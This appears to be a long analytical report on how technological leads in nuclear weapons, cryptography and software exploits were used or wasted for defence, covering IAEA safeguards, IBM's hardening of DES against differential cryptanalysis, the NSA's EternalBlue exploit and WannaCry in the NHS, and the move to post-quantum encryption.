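After 1949 the United States had to worry about many possible nuclear states instead of one. In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used nuclear fusion, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which would help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946. It oversees nuclear material but does not own it, partly because prospectors had found so much uranium that nobody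 could control every mine.

The IAEA thus depends on the inspection that the Acheson–Lilienthal report had distrusted. Its safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. A plant reports how much material it held at the start of a period ($I_0$), how much it received ($R$), how much it shipped out ($S$) and how much it holds at the end ($I_1$). Inspectors check the figures with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The material unaccounted for is

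$$\text{MUF} = (I_0 + R - S) - I_1.$$

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 150 kg left, so if inspectors find 142 kg, 8 kg is missing. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the amount from which a state could make a first bomb. But a 1% error in measuring the 800 kg would also come to 8 kg, so in a large plant a theft can look like a measurement error. The method also cannot find material at a site that the government has never reported.

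The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and required every other member to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Ireland had begun campaigning for such a treaty in 1958. The main negotiations followed China's first test, in October 1964.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water (a moderator) from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Officials in both supplier countries had already seen the danger. The National Security Archive records that an American atomic energy official called Atoms for Peace a "threat to peace" in 1955, and that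 in 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India against using Canadian material in an explosion.

The main exporters started meeting in London the next year, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common rules for their sales in 1978. By then Pakistan had acquired European designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

Iraq, unlike India, was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre about twice a year. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at the complex that earlier inspectors had visited. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. The earlier inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, as the rules required. In 1945 Groves had told a Senate committee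 that inspectors would have to be free to go "into every man's house", according to Time. Roger Richter warned another Senate committee about Iraq in 1981, just after he resigned as an IAEA inspector.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a government reports much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples of dust, which can reveal past enrichment. But the protocol applies only to the states that have accepted it, about 140 so far, and the governments most likely to cheat have the least reason to accept it.

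### Locks on American weapons

A permissive action link is a built-in lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The need for these locks grew in the late 1950s, when the United States stationed bombs and missiles with allied forces in Europe. A 1958 study at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, warned of accidental and unauthorised explosions. In late 1960 members of Congress toured the bases and saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American soldier. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962.

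The locks were safety work on the leader's own technology, and in Europe that work took only a few years from the first clear warning. But the Navy kept comparable locks off its missiles until the 1990s because it feared that a submarine might not receive a code in wartime. Although the United States owned the technology, it adopted locks quickly only where the people in charge of the weapons accepted them or the president overruled those people.

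### Warnings, shocks and measures

Most of the measures came long after someone had identified the problem.

| Measure | Earlier warning | Shock before it | In place or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of foreign tests | 1947 or before | None | Spring 1949 |
| Federal civil defence agency | 1945 | Soviet test, 1949; Korean War, 1950 | December 1950 |
| IAEA | 1946 | Soviet fusion test, August 1953 | 1957 |
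| Locks on weapons in Europe | 1958 | None | Ordered June 1962 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | Chinese test, October 1964 | In force 1970 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group rules | 1955 | Indian test, May 1974 | 1978 |
| Additional Protocol | 1945–1946 | Discoveries in Iraq, 1991 | 1997 |

The US executive branch could order test detection and weapon locks by itself, and it did so before any disaster. The other five measures needed Congress or foreign governments, and they followed what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden and visible shock that puts a known danger on the agenda. After the shock, the international measures still took about four to six years, at least as long as the American monopoly lasted. A country that waits for a shock before it starts negotiating will usually get an agreement too late to deal with the rival that caused the shock, though perhaps in time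 for the next rival.

### Fewer nuclear states than expected

This history can also be read much more favourably. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz listed Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as countries that might make a bomb in about five years, and only the first three ever did. Six countries had the bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, counting Israel, which has never admitted having it. Since then only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built one, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. On this reading, the world had decades to prepare and used them well, repairing the safeguards each time they failed.

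Safeguards only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. American guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Bombs are also expensive. Atoms for Peace, however, helped nuclear weapons spread, since India and Pakistan both drew on civilian assistance when they built theirs.

Safeguards also had an advantage over secrecy, because inspectors still had time after knowledge of bomb design had spread. Summerscales notes that every later scheme, like the 1946 plan, has concentrated on restricting materials rather than information. The design of a simple bomb has been widely understood for decades, but a government that wants one still needs a reactor or an enrichment plant, which takes years to build and is hard to hide.

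Inspection probably had the most effect on governments that were still undecided. Sweden worked on a bomb for years, gave it up in the 1960s and could then rely on safeguards to check that its neighbours were keeping their own promises not to build one. North Korea, however, had already decided to build a bomb. In 1992 IAEA inspectors, using methods they had adopted after Iraq, found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Other governments had 14 years' warning but failed to stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, three years after it left the treaty.

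## Secret knowledge of code-breaking and the US Data Encryption Standard

In the mid-1970s IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) knew how to attack ciphers with differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method that nobody had published. The NSA both broke foreign codes and protected the American government's communications. IBM designed a cipher to resist the attack, and in 1977 the government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified data. Academic researchers published the attack in 1990, so the lead lasted at least 16 years. By then banks around the world relied on DES, and every copy already resisted the attack.

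The cipher began as a commercial product. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to secure messages to its cash dispensers, according to NSA's declassified history of the Cold War. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, and a team under Walter Tuchman began improving it. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards wanted a single cipher for the whole government and had asked the NSA for help. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the design.

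### Following a difference through the cipher

DES encrypts 64 bits, or eight characters, at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits the block in half and repeats one operation, called a round, 16 times. Each round mixes one half with part of the key, looks up the result in eight substitution tables, shuffles the output and combines it with the other half. Each table replaces six bits with four. Without the tables, an attacker could solve for the key with simple algebra.

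DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who tries to trace one message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because the input to every table depends on unknown key bits. The attacker can instead trace the difference between two messages. Suppose the bits on their way to a table are 101100 in one message and 011000 in the other. They differ by 110100. If the key bits are 010011, the table receives 111111 and 001011, which also differ by 110100. Any other key would leave the same difference, since it flips the same positions in both messages.

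The tables disturb this pattern, but not evenly. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the first table in DES as an example. Of the 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, eight produce the output difference 0010, whereas an even spread would give two pairs for each of the 16 possible output differences. Half of the possible differences never occur. An attacker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time without knowing anything about the key.

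The attack links many such predictions into a chain that runs through the rounds. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt a huge number of message pairs, all with the same starting difference, and looks for pairs whose encrypted versions differ as the chain predicts. Those pairs probably followed the chain all the way. Only some values of the key bits used in the last round are consistent with that, so each pair helps narrow down the key. Every extra round makes the chain less likely to hold, so the number of messages needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of rounds.

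### How IBM strengthened the tables

Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design the tables, published the rules behind them two decades later. IBM's designers knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of their rules allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to lead to the same output difference. Another required that if two inputs differed in a single bit, their outputs differed in at least two. The difference then spread to more tables in the next round, so the attacker had to make more predictions.

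The best chain that remained involved three neighbouring tables in every second round. IBM added a rule specifically to make this chain less likely, and got the chances of passing the three tables down to 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32. An attacker can find ways around the first and last few rounds, but the chain still has to hold for 12, so all three predictions have to come true six times:

$$\left(\frac{7}{32}\times\frac{4}{32}\times\frac{5}{32}\right)^{6}\approx\frac{1}{1.6\times10^{14}}.$$

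The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis. In 1990, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack on the full 16 rounds followed in 1991. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they describe it as the first published attack to break the full cipher with less work than trying the keys one by one. But the victim's own machine would have to encrypt 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about five years at a million messages a second.

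The outcome depended heavily on the tables. An attacker gets past IBM's three tables about once in 234 attempts. If weaker tables had let the attacker past once in 30 attempts, the attack would have needed about 730 million messages, which the same machine could have encrypted in 12 minutes.

Under the condition set out at the start, IBM had 16 years to put a defence in place and needed only the time it took to design the cipher. Adoption took no extra time, because customers got the defence when they bought the cipher and did not have to know that the attack existed.

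The designers apparently did not have linear cryptanalysis in mind, and the standard's protection against it was much less deliberate. Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, published the attack in 1993. The attacker looks for sets of input and output bits that agree noticeably more or less than half the time. This takes about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker need only know what the messages say, not choose them. IBM had a rule that kept any single output bit from following the inputs too closely. Coppersmith does not recall a rule for combinations of output bits, though such a rule would have given better protection. The NSA may not have known about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it may have known and kept quiet.

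Coppersmith considers both attacks impractical against DES, and harder than trying every key.

### The 56-bit key

Some in the NSA had opposed helping at all, because a good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of the American government and defence companies on a large scale. This strengthened the argument that protecting one's own communications matters more than reading other people's.

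After deciding to help, NSA officials discussed how to limit the damage to their code-breaking. According to the NSA history, they asked whether a standard could be secure against everything except a massive search through the keys, yet "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by someone with very expensive equipment. The agency worked with IBM to strengthen the tables but pressed the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

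Each bit removed from a key halves the work of searching for it, so the compromise made the search 256 times easier. Martin Hellman of Stanford University and other critics said at once that the key was too short. At a government workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a special machine would cost $10–12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. These estimates appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) of its inquiry into the NSA's role. The great majority of scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

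In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. With equal luck, the same machine would have taken about 20 months to find a 64-bit key and 13 minutes to find a 48-bit key, the length the NSA had wanted.

The committee's scientists had been right about the first ten years, but people went on using DES long afterwards. According to the NSA history, the agency proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, but the banks had invested heavily in DES and asked for no changes for the time being. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. The government did not adopt a full replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, until 2001. Putting the defence in a standard made it quick to adopt but also tied users to a key length that was going out of date.

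### Designers without the secret

IBM published all of DES but not its reasons for choosing the tables. After talks with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal differential cryptanalysis and that the United States would lose its advantage over other countries in code-breaking. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, Tuchman recalled numbering the documents and locking them in safes.

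People designing ciphers elsewhere therefore lacked the most important safety rule of the time. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, which originally had four rounds. Bert den Boer broke it in 1988 using some of the ideas behind the differential attack, and in 1990 Sean Murphy broke it with only 20 chosen messages. FEAL was weaker than DES partly because it had fewer rounds, since DES with eight rounds was also easy to break. But NTT might have used more rounds from the start if it had known about the attack. In 1991 Biham and Shamir published attacks on FEAL, N-Hash, Snefru, Khafre, REDOC-II and LOKI. They also attacked Lucifer, the cipher from which IBM had developed DES.

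Secrecy also made it harder to trust the cipher that IBM had strengthened. In 1976 Hellman and several colleagues worked out some of the rules by studying the tables. But without knowing the attack, outsiders could not tell whether the hidden structure made DES stronger or gave the NSA a way in. Participants at a second workshop, in 1977, judged the algorithm sound but complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all of its design criteria. Many people still suspected a trap door, and Coppersmith's paper was partly an attempt to end that suspicion.

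The NSA tried to make its lead last by slowing academic research. Its lawyers drafted a law that would have let a new board restrict sensitive work on cryptography for up to five years, but it was never passed. The agency then agreed with universities on a voluntary review of papers before publication, and the reviewers asked for very few changes. The NSA may have slowed some researchers, but it did not stop two academics from finding the attack.

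### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), which also breaks codes and protects communications, had a lead in a method of defence. James Ellis, who worked for the part of GCHQ that protected government communications, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the vast quantities of secret keys they needed. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate securely.

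A wartime report from the Bell Telephone company changed Ellis's mind. It described a telephone on which the listener adds noise to the line to drown out the speaker. The listener can subtract the noise because they know what it was, but an eavesdropper cannot. Ellis realised that the sender and recipient need no shared secret if the recipient takes part in the encryption, and in 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle for written messages.

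Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and gives out their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can work out how to recover the 2, which is the remainder when 18 to the fifth power is divided by 7. Factoring 35 is easy, but factoring the product of two very large primes is extremely hard. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, wrote up a different method in January 1974 and later devised a simpler one for agreeing on a key over an open line.

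In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, along with Williamson's simpler method, which they had found independently. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ's lead in practical public-key encryption had therefore lasted less than three and a half years, although the agency did not disclose its discovery until 1997, as the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms.

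There is little evidence that GCHQ used this time for defence. Ellis declines to discuss specific applications. But in an internal paper of December 1977, eight months after RSA appeared, he wrote that people were now considering applications and that many of them worried about impostors. This suggests that GCHQ had not put the technique into service before outsiders caught up. The NSA later used RSA to exchange keys in the STU-III secure telephone, but by then the method had been public for years.

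Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of distributing keys. Ellis's account counts against this, because it starts from that problem. Schneier is more convincing on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The British did not think of them, and businesses that deal with strangers need them much more than an army does. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis said "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

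GCHQ's secrecy kept a form of protection from people who could have used it, rather than a weapon from an enemy. Those people included the banks and businesses that later built internet commerce on RSA and similar methods, which governments are now replacing for fear that quantum computers will break them. The NSA also came to see public-key encryption as a threat. It had earlier reviewed Rivest's application for research funding and passed it without comment because, according to the NSA history, it "did not spot the threat".

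### Two jobs in one agency

DES largely fits the explanation that a technological lead helped defence because the NSA could shape a single standard, and that it helped only as far as the agency's interest in code-breaking allowed. The NSA wanted strong tables but a short key, and it did not warn other designers. It later faced a similar choice over flaws in companies' software, which it could not fix without telling someone.

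This explanation overstates the NSA's role in the tables, however. IBM's own designers knew the attack and wrote the rules to resist it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had helped only indirectly with the tables, while the agency's history describes close cooperation to strengthen them. IBM also had a commercial reason to sell a sound cipher, and might well have hardened DES without any help. The evidence that the NSA influenced the key length is much stronger, because in both accounts the agency persuaded IBM to shorten the key. The committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but did not mention the agency's wish to leave the cipher open to attack, which became public when the NSA declassified its history.

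The NSA's defenders can reasonably reply that users could judge the risk from the key's length for themselves, and that the agency helped to remove a danger they could not see. Anyone could count the key's bits and estimate the cost of a search, and critics did so before the standard took effect. Worried users could encrypt each message three times with two keys, which raised the number of possible keys from 2⁵⁶ to 2¹¹². But they could not have found or repaired a weakness to differential cryptanalysis, because they did not know the method existed. The Senate committee also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, that IBM considered the key more than adequate for business, and that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money.

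The reply is a weaker defence of the NSA's silence towards other designers. In a public speech in 1979 Bobby Inman, the agency's director, argued that the uncontrolled spread of cryptographic knowledge endangered the country, and pointed out that the NSA would not be intercepting signals if it never broke any codes. Breaking codes gives the agency a reason to keep an attack secret, but also an interest in other people's ciphers staying weak. Companies and citizens in friendly countries may have used some of those ciphers too. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether the intelligence justified the silence, because what the agencies read by this method is still secret.

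## The NSA's stockpiled Windows exploit and WannaCry

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it secretly for more than five years before thieves obtained it. In May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, but many customers had not installed it.

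IBM could build its protection into DES before anyone bought the cipher, but Windows was already running on computers all over the world, and only Microsoft could patch it. The NSA's lead could help the owners of those computers only if the agency told Microsoft about the flaw, and a patch would gradually end the agency's use of that flaw.

### How the secret got out

Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the people who deployed EternalBlue marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it leaked. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, according to the copy of the Post's report in *Cybersecurity* (2017). The agency kept using it through a period that included several serious security breaches. The employees spoke anonymously and after the attack, so hindsight may have affected their account. If they are right, the NSA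 understood the danger and had reason to doubt that it could keep the flaw secret.

The NSA could use EternalBlue for years without revealing it, so nothing forced the agency to reconsider keeping it secret. The British government, by contrast, had to debate when to start using Window, because bombers would reveal it the first time they dropped it.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* reports that the agency warned Microsoft after learning that the group had EternalBlue, the agency's Windows exploit. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for every version of Windows it still supported. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and WannaCry used it in an attack that began on 12 May. NotPetya, which struck on 27 June, used it too. NotPetya also stole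 passwords from the computers it infected, so one unpatched machine could let it into patched ones on the same network.

The NSA's lead ended when the thieves took the exploit, perhaps before August 2016. By then the agency had held the lead for about five years and used it for espionage. Defenders could start work only on 14 March 2017, which gave them 31 days before anyone could download the exploit, 59 before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya. The 59 days before WannaCry were only about 3% of the time the NSA had known about the flaw.

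### Why hospitals had not installed the patch

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examines how WannaCry affected England's National Health Service (NHS), in which 236 local organisations called trusts run hospitals and other services. NHS Digital, which advised the trusts on computer security, had asked them to install the patch on 17 March and 28 April. WannaCry still locked 34 trusts out of some of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

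By the evening of 14 May, after a weekend of emergency work, 44% of GP practices had applied the necessary patches, so no more than 44% could have done so before the attack began. No similar figure exists for hospitals, because the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed NHS Digital's advice.

Most of the infected devices that NHS Digital identified ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated. Some of this equipment, such as MRI scanners, had XP built in, and hospitals had to rely on the manufacturers to update it.

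NHS Digital found that organisations with fairly mature security mostly followed its alerts, while vulnerable trusts did little to improve. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems. Trusts generally overestimated how ready they were and didn't see poor computer security as a risk to patients. Size also made computers harder to secure. About two-thirds of the infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust, and some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to look after.

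NHS Digital issued 39 security alerts between March and May 2017, so the Windows alerts also had to compete for attention. According to Goodin's summary of the Washington Post's account, the NSA officials who warned Microsoft did not tell the public how severe the flaw was. They knew better than anyone what EternalBlue could do, and a public warning might have led organisations to prioritise this patch. It might also have encouraged attackers to study the patch and work out the flaw.

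Correctly managed firewalls on trusts' internet connections would have kept WannaCry out even without the patch. Trusts could also have cut XP machines off from the rest of the network, though this would have meant more manual work.

### Luck and damage

A security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more devices on the evening of the first day by activating a "kill switch" built into the program. At least 56% of GP practices lacked the patch when the attack began, but it infected only about 8% of practices. Many escaped because of the kill switch, firewalls or the timing of the attack, which began on a Friday shortly before most practices closed for the weekend. The NHS would probably have suffered far more if the researcher had taken another day to activate the kill switch.

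NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients and paid no ransom. The health service had not calculated the cost of the disruption when the National Audit Office published its report.

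Estimates of the worldwide damage are vague. According to a report in Task & Purpose, state hackers from North Korea, Russia and later China used EternalBlue and left "billions of dollars" in damage. That total covers several attacks, and EternalBlue was not the only cause, since NotPetya also relied on stolen passwords.

### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

The slow retirement of Windows XP suggests that an extra year's notice of one more flaw might have achieved little. In 2014 the government wrote to hospital trusts, telling them they needed robust plans to leave XP by April 2015. Two years after that deadline, thousands of devices still used it.

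The NSA had EternalBlue by about 2012, when Microsoft was still updating Windows XP. A patch then would have reached many XP machines through routine updates, and computers bought later would have come with the fix installed. Microsoft released an XP patch within a day of WannaCry, which suggests that its support policy, more than any technical difficulty, had kept one from ordinary XP users.

Later evidence gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance found that attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and less as time goes on. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2013 or 2014, most of that period would have been over before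 the Shadow Brokers published anything. Some machines would still have been open to attack, but a self-spreading program needs many such machines to cause as much damage as WannaCry did.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh their competing interests, or "equities". The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Inside Privacy attributes the release partly to criticism over attacks using flaws the government had withheld. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The NSA, which has much to gain from keeping flaws secret, provides the secretariat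 that runs the process.

The process was older than the published rules. In 2014 Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, set out nine of the questions officials ask. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reproduces them. Officials consider how widely critical infrastructure uses the software, how much harm an enemy could do, how badly they need the intelligence and whether they could get it another way. They also consider whether they could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it, and how likely someone else is to discover it. None of the nine questions is about how likely someone is to steal it.

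Rob Joyce, who later held Daniel's post, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). A foreign intelligence service or a careful terrorist group may install every patch promptly, so a flaw unknown to the software's maker may be the only way into its computers.

Ablon and Bogart also argue that an agency that discloses the software flaws it knows about gains little protection and loses tools while its rivals keep theirs. If flaws are plentiful, an attacker can find another after one is repaired. If they are scarce and hard to find, a rival probably won't find the same one. The argument works best for ordinary flaws. EternalBlue impressed even the people whose job was to use such tools, so an attacker without it could not simply have found something equally good.

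According to Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, NSA director Michael Rogers said that the government disclosed 91% of the flaws it found. That percentage counts every flaw equally, but most of the danger may come from the few that an agency finds too useful to disclose.

Official figures published since then reveal little about the flaws the government keeps. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, counts 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were disclosed after the government reconsidered earlier cases, so it does sometimes release a flaw it had held back. The office did not know how many of the 39 the makers had patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that agencies can exclude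 some flaws from review, and that the number excluded appears only in a classified report to Congress.

### How often others find the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw depends heavily on how long it stays secret. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of this.

Ablon and Bogart, who worked at RAND, obtained records of 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaws they used became public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

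*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two parties independently reported the same serious flaw to a product's developers. It covered 2,679 flaws in two web browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library of encryption software. A second party reported 340 of them, or 12.7%.

| Flaws studied | Number | Share that others also found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
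| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% | Herr and colleagues |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% | Herr and colleagues |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% | Herr and colleagues |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% | Herr and colleagues |
| Private group's exploits, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.7% in a typical year; 40% over 14 years | Ablon and Bogart |

Much of the gap comes from what the studies counted. The RAND collection consisted of flaws that skilled people had turned into working attacks and kept secret. The other study used flaws that somebody had already reported, in products that many researchers were searching at the same time, often with the same automated tools. Some of those flaws may have been easy to find but hard to turn into attacks. Figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs rewards programmes for reporting flaws, support this explanation. Second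 reports were less common for the most severe flaws (16.9%) than for the next tier (28.1%).

Herr and colleagues may also have missed many rediscoveries. They could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch became public, since nobody has much reason to report a flaw after that. Criminals and spies who find a flaw don't report it.

The RAND study has a similar limitation. It compared the collection with public disclosures because an enemy's stockpile wasn't available, and called this a "weak assumption". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of secrecy mainly want to know how often hostile agencies secretly find the same flaws, which neither study could observe.

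An early version of the paper by Herr and colleagues applied its rates to the NSA's own stock of flaws. Herr and Schneier (2017) withdrew that claim in *What You See Is What You Get* because nobody outside government knows which flaws the agency holds. They also corrected the Chrome figures, which had counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically. The revised paper notes that, of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, attackers had already used one, and the software's maker had patched it. This is direct evidence, but five flaws are too few to give a reliable rate.

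Even the RAND figures are less reassuring than 5.7% sounds. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, whereas a steady loss of 5.7% a year would have removed only about 8% by then. The low annual figure probably reflects a stock full of older flaws that had already survived their riskiest period, since Ablon and Bogart found that rediscovery often came within the first year. The chance that a flaw becomes public within five years, roughly as long as the NSA had kept EternalBlue, depends on which of their figures one uses:

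$$1-e^{-5/6.9}\approx 52\%, \qquad 1-(1-0.057)^5\approx 25\%.$$

The first calculation assumes a constant risk and an average life of 6.9 years, and the second uses the annual rate. By either calculation, an agency that plans to keep a flaw for five years faces a substantial risk of losing it to rediscovery alone.

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching, so they are a poor guide to 2026, when AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws much faster. Even before that, attackers were getting better at finding unknown flaws. Most of the flaws they exploited most often in 2023 had begun as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022, according to a Five Eyes finding that Schneier on Security quotes. This weakens the assumption that a secret flaw is safe, though it doesn't measure rediscovery, because it doesn't show whether anyone else already knew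 about those flaws.

### Losing a whole stockpile at once

The NSA lost its lead to theft before anyone is known to have rediscovered the flaw. At RAND's annual rediscovery rate, an agency with 50 exploits would lose about three a year and could replace them as it went, but a thief could take all 50 in a day. The thief would also have working exploits, whereas someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to write one, which took the group in the RAND study a median of 22 days.

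Soviet spies shortened the American nuclear lead by only a year or two, because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and mine uranium. Using or copying EternalBlue required no factories, so when the Shadow Brokers published it, they gave the NSA's exploit to every government and criminal group with an internet connection.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, focused his criticism after WannaCry on theft. Fortune (2017) quotes him complaining that exploits in government hands had repeatedly "leaked into the public domain and caused widespread damage", and comparing this to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Smith had an interest in drawing attention away from Microsoft, which had written the faulty software and stopped updating XP. But the NSA did fail to keep the exploit secure, and hospitals that had no say in the decision to keep it suffered some of the damage.

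Disclosing a flaw after a fixed period of use, say two years, would limit both kinds of loss. An agency would hold fewer exploits at any one time, and a thief who stole its files would find many exploits for flaws that people had already patched. But the agency would also lose good tools while they still worked. It might not find an equal replacement for an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue, though that power was also the best reason to repair the flaw early.

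## The move to encryption that resists quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a method for breaking public-key encryption with a large quantum computer. As far as the public knows, nobody has yet built a machine big enough to use it on real keys. Everyone who relies on this encryption has therefore had more than thirty years' notice, compared with the 59 days hospitals had to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry.

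For most of that time nobody had a lead in the sense used so far, because nobody had the capability. The time to prepare came from a forecast, which Toner counts as one way to lengthen an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies used the time to design post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems thought to be hard for quantum computers too. They were still installing it in December 2026, when two AI companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in encryption already in use.

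### How a quantum computer would break the encryption

RSA is safe only while nobody can factor the large number in the public key. Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, when successive powers of 8 are divided by 35, the number from Cocks's example, the remainders are 8, 29, 22 and 1, and then they repeat. The pattern repeats every four steps, so 8⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 35. It also equals (8² − 1) × (8² + 1), or 63 × 65. Neither 63 nor 65 is a multiple of 35, so each must contain one of its factors. 63 contains the 7 and 65 contains the 5.

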